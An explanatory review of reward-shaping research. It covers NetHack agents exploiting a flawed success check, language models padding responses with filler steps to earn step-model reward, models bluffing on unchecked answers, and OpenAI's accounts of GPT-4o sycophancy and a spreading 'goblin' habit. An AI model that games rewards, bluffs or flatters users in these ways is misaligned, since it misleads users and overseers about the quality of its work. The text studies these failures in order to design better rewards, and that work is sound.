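Klissarov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that meant nearly the same thing. They called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", mentioned improvement towards the goal and asked Llama 2 to comment on uncertainty. Agents trained with the resulting bonus learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. On the score task the two prompts gave similar results, perhaps because many styles of play can earn a high score. The rewording led agents to a different solution, but the flaw in the success check remained because the check was the same in both versions.

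In an appendix, the researchers closed the loophole by counting success only when the agent was not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still solved this version, though less often, so the bonus had also taught skills useful for the real task. Agents trained on the bonus alone did only slightly better than the comparison methods.

Bonuses from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 also led to much more consistent success on the original oracle task than bonuses from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. Since hallucinating counted as success, the improvement could have come from a more helpful bonus or from one that made the exploit easier to learn.

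A reader of D'Oro's post doubted that the trick could work so often. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so the reader estimated that an agent would need to spend about 137 turns beside a monster for a 30% chance of seeing the oracle, which a beginner's character would rarely survive. The reader also asked whether the check accepted any character drawn with the same symbol, in which case standing next to a shopkeeper would be easier.

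After re-examining the agent and the code, one of the paper's two lead authors replied that the code did check specifically for the oracle. But pressing Enter changed the monster's hallucinated appearance without advancing the game, so the agent could press it repeatedly until the monster looked like the oracle, with no risk of being attacked. This corrects the paper's account, in which the agent had to survive a dangerous encounter. The trick relied on a quirk of the controls as well as the flawed check.

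Another reader asked whether Llama 2 had suggested hallucinating. Someone who had discussed the work with an author replied that it had not. The language model only supplied preferences between messages, and reinforcement learning found the strategy.

### False positives in vision-language rewards

Motif depends on a game that describes events in words. A vision-language model can instead work from the screen image. It converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, and it is trained so that a picture and its description get similar lists. A common measure of the match is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

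In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this similarity to reward agents for following a written walkthrough, with instructions such as "climb down the middle ladder". They first trained the vision-language model further on expert play from each game, then tested the method in Montezuma's Revenge, in a grid game where the agent must touch objects in a set order, and in Crafter, a survival game. The table gives results for a version that evaluates single frames. Each score combines success rates on the parts of a game, so scores are comparable only within a column.

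| Bonus | Montezuma's Revenge | Grid game | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Vision-language | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Vision-language and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Corrected vision-language | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Corrected vision-language and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Without correction, the vision-language bonus did worse than no bonus in all three games. A version that compared changes across several frames also did worse.

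The main problem was that the models gave high scores to behaviour that did not follow the instruction. They still did so when Huang and colleagues played a clip backwards, added "do not" to an instruction or swapped the order of two steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards across large parts of the map, even for falling off cliffs. On held-out expert play from Crafter, about 98% of the matches that the models accepted were correct, but those tests did not cover the situations that a learning agent reaches. Robots exploited the same weakness in success classifiers. Crafter is a weak test of the scores themselves because the fixed walkthrough also held agents back. For example, it contained no instruction for a zombie attack.

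Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives, where correct behaviour goes unrewarded. To test this without a vision-language model, they computed rewards from the game's internal state. One version omitted a percentage of the correct rewards, and another kept them all but added one-off rewards of 0.1 across the same percentage of the map. The false positives lowered performance more, but there may also have been more of them, because a map contains many more ordinary locations than correct targets.

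A second experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The learning score is higher when an agent earns reward earlier in training:

| Reward added to the task reward | Learning score | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Novelty | 0.550 | 100% |
| Perfect instruction reward | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty and perfect instruction reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty and instruction reward, with small rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
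| Novelty and instruction reward, ignoring the order of steps | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Novelty alone is equivalent to an instruction reward that misses every success, and it did much better than either instruction reward with false positives. It even beat the perfect instruction reward, because it led the agent to a shortcut that the walkthrough left out.

In the version that ignored order, agents kept pursuing the reward for the last instruction, walking left to the door, without first getting the key. Completing every step would have earned them the largest total, so the false positives did not change the best policy. The agents failed to learn that policy, a training failure like the one Metoyer found with the reset action.

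Huang and colleagues also show theoretically that when a bonus estimates future reward, overestimates can greatly increase the upper bound on how much task return the agent loses. The argument compares worst cases, so it does not establish that a given false positive reduces task return more than a given false negative.

### Paying once and discounting frequent signals

Their remedy, BiMI, replaces the continuous similarity score with a single payment. Huang and colleagues choose a threshold q that about 90% of known correct matches exceed. If an instruction's match reaches q, the bonus is

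max(1 − f, 0)

where f is the share of steps on which the same instruction passed the threshold during the previous round of training. Below q the bonus is zero. If "climb the ladder" passed on 5% of steps, the payment is 0.95. If it passed on 90% of steps, which suggests that the model sees ladders everywhere, the payment is 0.1. After one payment the system moves on to the next instruction.

By the paper's calculation, this correction improved the single-frame version by an average of 67% across the three games and the multi-frame version by 22%. In the grid game, however, the corrected bonus combined with novelty scored 57.7, against 55.5 for novelty alone. In Crafter, every version with a vision-language bonus scored below agents with no bonus. The combination clearly beat novelty alone only in Montezuma's Revenge, by 0.267 to 0.174. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing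 harm that the original bonus had caused.

In Crafter, discounting frequent signals made the results worse. The agent has to drink water repeatedly to survive, and the formula treats a signal that recurs for a good reason the same as one that recurs by mistake.

### Rewards that a language model writes as code

A language model can write the formula for the bonus instead of scoring behaviour, and a designer can then read that formula like any hand-written term. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write short programs that calculate a shaped reward from information such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. They then trained agents with these programs, mainly on grid games with keys, doors and obstacles.

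Programs from a single attempt were unreliable. In a key-and-door game on an 8 × 8 grid, they raised the average success rate from 2.3% to 58.3%, but some programs worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. In a game with a strip of lava, they lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%.

Wang and colleagues call one of the most damaging errors reward flooding. One program gave a bonus of 0.02 for every step forward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonuses from walking forever could total as much as 2, while the task reward is at most 1. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. Other programs confused the numbers that stand for different actions, or relied on information that the game did not provide. A few may have given bonuses too small to help.

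Wang and colleagues then let the model revise its programs. They trained an agent for 500 attempts, measured its reward and success rate, and gave the results to the language model, for up to three rounds. If the average reward exceeded 0.5 while fewer than 20% of attempts succeeded, the feedback warned of reward hacking. The next table compares average success over up to ten training runs:

| Source of the bonus | Key-and-door game | Key-and-corridor game |
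|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| People | 100% | 29.2% |
| Haiku, one attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Haiku, revised from the numbers alone | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, with a list of common errors | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, with a specific diagnosis as well | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Much of the gain comes from the general list of errors, and it is statistically uncertain whether the specific diagnosis adds to it. In a stricter experiment, each model received the list and a complete description of the game before its first attempt. Revision then made no statistically clear difference in any of six comparisons across two games and three language models. On the key-and-corridor game, for example, Claude Opus 5 went from 84.2% to 99.9%, while Haiku went from 52.1% to 46.5%. A full description at the start may help a designer as much as several rounds of correction.

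The warning about reward hacking was prone to false positives. Simulated running has no pass-or-fail result, so the software recorded a success rate of zero, and every high reward triggered the warning. In response, the language model deleted useful parts of its reward.

To find out how much the program mattered, Wang and colleagues trained agents with every combination of five programs and five random starting points. The choice of program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success in the key-and-door game (95% interval: 66% to 100%) and 50% in the key-and-corridor game (0% to 90%).

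Adding a novelty bonus to the one-attempt programs reduced success in the key-and-door game from 58.3% to 0.1%, but the same kind of addition helped in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The weights may explain the difference, since reducing the novelty weight tenfold made agents trained with novelty alone succeed in a smaller version of the game.

### A learned reward that replaces an absent one

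In all these experiments the bonus is available throughout training. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, studied what happens when it disappears, using a simulated caregiver to model how children acquire values. In a small grid, the caregiver gives the agent a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square, while the environment only subtracts 0.045 for each step forward. The caregiver's reward therefore adds a requirement to the task, and without it the best policy is never to move forward.

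After 6,000 attempts the caregiver left. Agents that kept training soon stopped reaching the square. A style or safety habit learned from a bonus could disappear in the same way if it takes effort and later training includes only the task reward.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave other agents a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the state and the action. When the caregiver left, the network's prediction replaced the missing reward. These agents kept reaching the square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

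Agents that had trained with one obstacle also continued to improve on grids with five obstacles when guided only by the learned reward. They did significantly better than agents whose training had stopped, and their performance did not differ significantly from that of agents that still received the true reward. Predicting the reward for one step is easier than choosing a whole sequence of actions, which may be why the reward network generalised better than the policy.

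The result depended on an accurate network. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agents' predicted reward rose after the caregiver left, but the number of squares they reached fell. The agents had learned to move in loops that the network scored highly. Any false reward above 0.045 makes a step forward worthwhile, and no true reward remained to correct the error.

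In a further test, the caregiver rewarded the agent when another player reached a goal, which the player could do only if the agent moved a boulder out of the way. With the learned reward, the agent kept helping after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner warn that a caregiver might more naturally praise the agent for moving the boulder. The agent would then learn to treat moving boulders as the objective, whether or not it helped anyone.

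## Language-model experiments that add a learned reward to a correctness check

A program can grade many of a language model's answers, for example by comparing the final number in a mathematics solution with the known answer or by running code against tests. This gives a task reward without a trained network, but the reward arrives only at the end, so a solution with one mistake in ten steps gets the same 0 as nonsense. The reward also doesn't depend on how the model reached a correct answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that this encourages models to guess and then invent reasoning to go with the guess.

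Researchers have therefore added a bonus from a second trained model. This may be an outcome model, which estimates the probability that a whole response is correct, or a process reward model (also called a step model), which scores each reasoning step. Most of the experiments use these scores to guide the language model towards correct answers.

### Filler steps that earn reward

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added both kinds of score to a correctness reward and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. To label a step for the step model, they had a larger model finish the solution eight times from that point and counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A sentence that adds nothing can easily pass this test, because the larger model can still reach the right answer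 after it.

The next table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training lasted five epochs (passes through the training problems) except where the table gives an earlier result.

| Bonus added to the correctness reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| None | 30.6% |
| Outcome model | 30.6% |
| Step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% |
| Normalised step scores, after two epochs | 29.7% |
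| Normalised step scores, after five epochs | 12.4% |
| Clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| Clipped differences | 31.4% |

The outcome model made no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because it only estimates what the correctness check already measures.

The plain step scores more than halved the model's accuracy. The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. On one problem about a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, and its total reward reached 146. Gao and colleagues gave the step scores a weight of 1 and a correct answer a weight of 5, so six filler steps scoring 0.9 each earned more than a correct answer.

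Gao and colleagues tested two common remedies for long responses by padding existing solutions with meaningless or repeated steps and comparing the rewards. Padding could still raise the reward when each step carried a constant penalty. It could also raise the reward when the total was divided by the number of steps, if the padding repeated the last sentence often enough.

The same problem affects language models that refine a whole passage gradually instead of writing it word by word. In *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025), a step model's score rose steadily during training while accuracy on MATH fell.

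### Putting a ceiling on the step scores

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies that limit the total bonus. One of them, clipping, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets positive results to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a score of 0.98 becomes 0 and a score of 0.6 becomes −0.3. Filler steps then earn nothing, and every step that scores below the threshold lowers the total, which can't rise above zero but has no lower limit. Like the logarithm of a success classifier's output, this penalises long attempts.

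The other remedy gives each step a bonus equal to its own score minus the next step's score, except that the last step gets no bonus and the one before it keeps its full score. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the bonuses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, and further steps cannot raise that total. Since no score exceeds 1 and a correct answer is worth 5, no wrong answer can earn as much as a correct one.

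These differences resemble potential-based shaping but lack its guarantee, because each bonus subtracts the next step's score instead of the previous step's. Each step is therefore credited with its own score during training, so the scores can affect how the finished model reasons.

Across six models, combining the two remedies changed accuracy on MATH by between -0.4 and +0.9 percentage points compared with the correctness reward alone. There were no repeated training runs, so gains this small could be due to chance. The remedies helped mostly by removing the harm that the plain scores had done, as in the experiments that corrected vision-language rewards.

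Another way to limit the bonus is to count step scores only when the answer is wrong. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a calculus problem whose answer is 117. That answer receives 1, a known near miss of 118 receives 0.6, and any other response receives its step score. A response that repeats itself without reaching the right answer loses 0.3. Padding a correct solution therefore doesn't raise its reward, and the correct answer always receives the highest reward as long as every step score is below 1.

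### The sum of the scores against their minimum

Suppose one response solves a problem in four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. Another restates the problem eight times, scoring 0.9 each time, and then makes a wrong step that scores 0.1.

| | Correct solution | Padded wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step scores | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| Sum, plus 1 for a correct answer | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| Minimum step score | 0.8 | 0.1 |
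| Minimum, plus 1 for a correct answer | 1.8 | 0.1 |

Under the sum, the correct solution scores higher only if a correct answer is worth more than 3.9, and each further restatement raises that threshold by 0.9. No fixed weight is enough if the model can keep adding steps. The minimum can never exceed 1, so with any correctness reward above 1, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

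In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models with both versions. They took the idea from the use of step models to pick the best of many finished answers, where each answer is usually judged by its worst step. Their step model, used in much the same way, raised accuracy on MATH from 42.4% for a single answer to 62.6% when selecting from 1,024 answers per problem.

The two versions also give steps different credit during training. The next table shows a response in which the model planned for three steps and then attempted a solution. Under the sum, a step's credit is its own score plus all later scores. Under the minimum, every step up to the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get no credit.

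| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9, solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

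When the scores are summed, the update makes planning more likely and solving less likely, and models learned to plan without attempting a solution. Taking the minimum instead makes the whole failed attempt less likely, much as a correctness check would. In practice, Cheng and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the minimum, which multiplies each score by a weight and gives the lowest score nearly all the weight. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give a total of about 0.101.

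They trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems, and in the combined version only a tenth of the problems had a correctness reward. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, with or without that reward. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. These are the averages for the same seven-billion-parameter model with the minimum:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
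|---|---|
| Correctness on every problem | 48.3% |
| Step scores only | 49.3% |
| Step scores, plus correctness on a tenth of problems | 53.3% |

Training with step scores also needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH. However, the combination's 5-point lead comes mostly from one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was about 0.6 points. In a general-purpose model of the same size, the lead was 3.8 points and spread more evenly, which is better evidence that the step scores helped.

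Taking the minimum did not make the step scores safe to use alone. In every run without a correctness reward, the model eventually learned to give responses that scored well but solved nothing, such as "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty reply. The step model reads from left to right, so its high score for a harmless opening could not account for the lack of a solution afterward. In the run that Cheng and colleagues describe in detail, these responses began at training step 270. Adding correctness rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented them.

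### DeepSeek-R1: few learned rewards, used late

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two large reasoning models and the company's decision not to use step scores. DeepSeek trained the first model, R1-Zero, with two hand-written rewards of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. Over 10,400 updates, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

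The researchers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen language models exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to counter this would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. They had also tried models that score each reasoning step, but found it hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. These models were useful for ranking finished answers, but did not help enough in training to justify the extra computation.

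This is compatible with the results in *Stop Summation*, where Cheng and colleagues trained their mathematics models for at most 500 updates and the runs without a correctness reward still failed. A run twenty times as long gives a model far more opportunity to find errors in the scores. But *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the decision to experience during development and gives no figures from a controlled comparison.

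The second model, R1, did learn partly from trained reward models, because no rule can check whether an essay is helpful. A helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses, and a safety model from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The developers limited their influence in several ways:

- The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 updates, and rewards from preferences entered only in the last 400. The developers found that more updates with these rewards could lead to reward hacking.
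- The helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user reads, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it. The safety model scored everything.
- Mathematics and coding problems kept their hand-written rewards, while the learned rewards applied to general prompts. A pleasant style therefore could not compensate for a wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

In that final stage, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, two tests of which responses people are likely to prefer. The ArenaHard gain is harder to interpret because the helpfulness model learned from another language model's judgements, which the developers collected using ArenaHard's prompt format. R1's AIME accuracy went from 78.1% to 79.8%, so the learned rewards caused no visible loss in mathematics.

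R1-Zero had mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, so the developers also added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. They accepted a slight drop in performance because the reward made the reasoning easier to read. Using the intended language is an added requirement that a simple formula can measure, so this reward avoids the false positives of a trained network.

### Scores for stated confidence

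A developer may also want a model to state how likely its answer is to be right. Here the confidence comes from the model in training, and a formula compares it with the correctness check. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. One possible reward is

c − β(q − c)²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the model does best by stating q = p. The expected reward is then p − βp(1 − p), which is p² for β = 1. This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

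A logarithmic penalty also encourages honest confidence, but it has no limit. It subtracts −log q when the answer is right and −log(1 − q) when it is wrong. These are the expected rewards for a model that states its confidence honestly, with a weight of 1 on the penalty:

| Chance that the answer is right | Quadratic penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
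| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic penalty, a model can earn 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. A sincere attempt has a higher expected reward only if its chance of success is above about 65%. The quadratic penalty avoids this problem because it never exceeds its weight, β, so when β is at most 1 it cannot cancel the gain from a better chance of being right.

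A limited penalty can still override correctness if its weight is too large. With β = 2, the quadratic penalty also favours a deliberately wrong answer over any attempt with less than a 50% chance of being correct. The quadratic penalty has a range of safe weights, but no positive weight makes the logarithmic penalty safe at every p. A small weight on the logarithmic penalty may be good enough in practice, since at β = 0.1 it discourages only attempts whose chance of being correct is below about one in 8,000.

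### Varying the payment for an unchecked answer

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured how a model's behaviour changes with the balance between two rewards. In one task, the model reads a short Python function. It can report a bug and give an input on which the function fails, and it receives a reward r if a program confirms the failure. Or it can declare the function correct, which is a bluff if the function has a bug, and receive a fixed reward b without any check.

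Suppose the model's attempts to demonstrate a bug succeed with probability p. An honest attempt earns an average reward of pr and a bluff earns b, so honesty earns more reward when pr > b. One of the coding models succeeded 73.5% of the time before training, so with r = 1, bluffing would earn it more reward if b exceeded 0.735.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold with two coding models, with logic puzzles and with school mathematics, where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". They called a run collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the items where bluffing was possible. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed.

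Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model improved at the task in time. On one set of logic puzzles, with pr/b at 0.95, honesty fell in all four training runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Comparison runs rewarded the honest verdict at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The average reward started out the same but no longer rose as the model got better at the task, and honesty collapsed in all four runs.

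A very high reward for honest verdicts also caused errors. When the ratio pr/b was 3, the coding models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct, because they had learned to report bugs too often. A ratio of 2 did not cause this problem. The useful weights therefore lie between two limits, and the lower limit changes with the model's success rate.

This suggests starting with a large reward for checked answers and reducing it once the model has improved. On harder logic puzzles with pr/b at 0.92, three models trained this way remained at least 67% honest. Models trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and none was more than 47% honest after 160 updates. The runs used GRPO without dividing by the group's standard deviation, a step that shifts the threshold. The bonus was also fixed, whereas a learned score would vary between responses, so the exact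 limits would not apply to a learned bonus.

### Crediting a tool by the change in the answer

A correctness check can supply intermediate rewards without a second trained model. In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. Cropping helps when it reveals a small detail, but it can also mislead the model or make no difference.

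Feng and colleagues make the model give a short answer just before it runs the code and another after it examines the result. The correctness check scores each answer as 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. The bonus is the second score minus the first. Code that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns 2, code that does the opposite earns −2, and code that leaves the score unchanged earns 0. Using the difference instead of the second score alone prevents the model from earning the bonus by writing its conclusion early and then running pointless code, because an early conclusion raises both scores equally.

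Another rule determines which parts of a response get credit for the final answer. If the model was already right before running the code, the code and the reasoning after it get no credit. If the code made a right answer wrong, the earlier reasoning gets no blame. Like GDPO, the method normalises the two rewards separately before combining them.

The bonus has the form of potential-based shaping but covers only part of the response. Full potential-based shaping would also reward the reasoning before the code for improving the answer, and the early answer's score would cancel out of the total. Without that reward, the model can get a larger bonus by reasoning badly at first. If two responses both end with the right answer, the one that was wrong before running the code gets a bonus of 2, while the one that was already right gets 0. If a model learned to do this, the scores of its early answers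 would fall during training.

The trained model averaged 68.1% on twelve image benchmarks, and the best other tool-using model in the comparison averaged 63.7%. The models differ in much more than their bonus, so the result does not show how much the bonus contributed.

### When the correctness check is the weaker signal

The correctness check can also be wrong. In one run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores while still taking the minimum. At update 361, the model began producing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from responses flagged by a repetition detector helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed. The step model had not learned to recognise such repetition, so neither reward corrected the other.

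In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse how a flawed check can misdirect training. They assume that the check accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 60% of responses at first and a tenth of those are wrong, so 54% of all responses are correct. If training raises the acceptance rate to 70% but a quarter of the accepted responses are now wrong, the measured reward rises while the share of correct responses falls to 52.5%.

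They prove that this happens whenever the growing share of wrong responses among those the check accepts removes more correct responses than the rise in acceptance adds. The process can reinforce itself, because wrong responses influence the next update more as their share of accepted responses grows.

Moya and colleagues also prove that one cannot detect the problem from the training record, which contains the prompts, the responses and the check's verdicts, because it would look the same if every accepted response were correct. No adjustment based only on that record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. They propose auditing some accepted responses for actual correctness and using the results to correct the training updates. In their language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, and auditing only some of the responses reversed the decline.

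A step model trained on human judgements also brings in information from outside the check, so it could help in the same way, provided its own errors don't mislead the policy. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested several flawed rewards on a task where they could calculate the true reward exactly. A four-billion-parameter model explained why a set of access rules would allow or block a request. Each request had ten features, and a program could determine exactly which of them mattered to the decision. An explanation scored well if it cited those features and no others. The true score was 0.73 before training, and these are the results after 150 updates:

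| What the training reward measured | Final training reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| How many of the relevant features the explanation cited | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Whether the decision was right | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Under the two rewards that did not penalize irrelevant features, the model learned to cite more of them. One explanation from late in training named eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. Adding material could raise these rewards but never lower them, which is also the weakness of summing step scores. The reward for the decision alone failed because nearly every response contained the right decision. Rewards therefore rarely differed between attempts, and 137 of the 150 updates gave the model nothing to learn from.

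A reward from a language-model judge did no measurable harm, because it mostly ranked explanations in the right order. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend testing a reward before training, by scoring pairs of responses of known quality and counting how often the worse one scores higher. With the reward for citing enough features, the worse response scored higher in 21% of pairs. Training on that reward gave a lower true score than training on the exact reward in all ten replication runs, and a clearly lower one in seven. The size of the loss varied between set-ups, and five planned attempts to explain that variation failed.

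## Developers' reports on deployed chat models

No single program can check whether a chat assistant's answer is good, so developers train these models on many rewards at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists rewards for ChatGPT that are meant to assess, among other things, whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI has traced two unwanted changes in ChatGPT at least partly to rewards of this kind. In 2025 the model began to flatter its users, and over the following year its successors developed a habit of mentioning goblins.

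### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honest or sensible answers. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

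OpenAI knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks users' ratings probably added to the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable responses.

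Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply to a bad business plan 0.3 higher than a flattering one. Adding a reward that favours flattery by 0.2 leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.1, but a second change with the same effect puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.1. Tests of one reward at a time also miss misalignment by composition, which appeared in the NetHack experiments.

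### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI also tested the combined update before release. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. However, none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which gave the update to a small share of users, people seemed to like it.

Those A/B tests were a weak check on the new reward because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, and usage. A model trained partly to earn high ratings should do well on such a test even if its answers haven't improved.

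A/B tests also influenced which version OpenAI released. In a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company tested a handful of candidates on users. Users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and came back more often when they used it. Picking the most popular candidate can favour flattery even if no training reward does, so some of the sycophancy may have come from this choice rather than from the training.

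Testers who talked to the model were less satisfied. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but says that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user tests, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

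The rollback does not show how much the new reward contributed. OpenAI restored a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. If the ratings reward first appeared in April, something else must have affected the March version. However, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, describes user ratings as a normal part of training and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, without mentioning a new reward. The ratings may therefore have had some influence before April, in a form that neither account describes. Willison, who writes a blog about AI, called the shorter account "relatively thin" but compared the later one to a good report on a service outage.

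### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins across several models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, and it did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

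The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that the words were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen the optional "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor who acknowledges the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as without the setting. The other third of the mentions appeared in responses to users who had not chosen it.

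Instructions to be playful might produce some mentions of goblins even if training did not encourage them. To look for a cause in the rewards, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses that contained the two words with responses to the same training task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the responses that contained the words. That percentage does not indicate how large the preference was.

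A reward that even slightly favors a word, such as "goblin", can make it much more common, because each new batch of responses contains more uses to reinforce. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. A scorer that evaluates each response separately might reasonably rate it highly, because it can't detect that thousands of other responses contain the same joke.

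OpenAI applied this reward only to training prompts with the Nerdy instructions. But as the words became more common in responses with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. For example, if mentions tripled from 3% to 9% of Nerdy responses, they might also have tripled from 0.1% to 0.3% of the others. The same network produces both kinds of response, so an update that makes a word more likely under one prompt can also make it more likely under another.

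OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour. The parallel increases support this, but they would also occur if some other reward favoured goblins under every prompt. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

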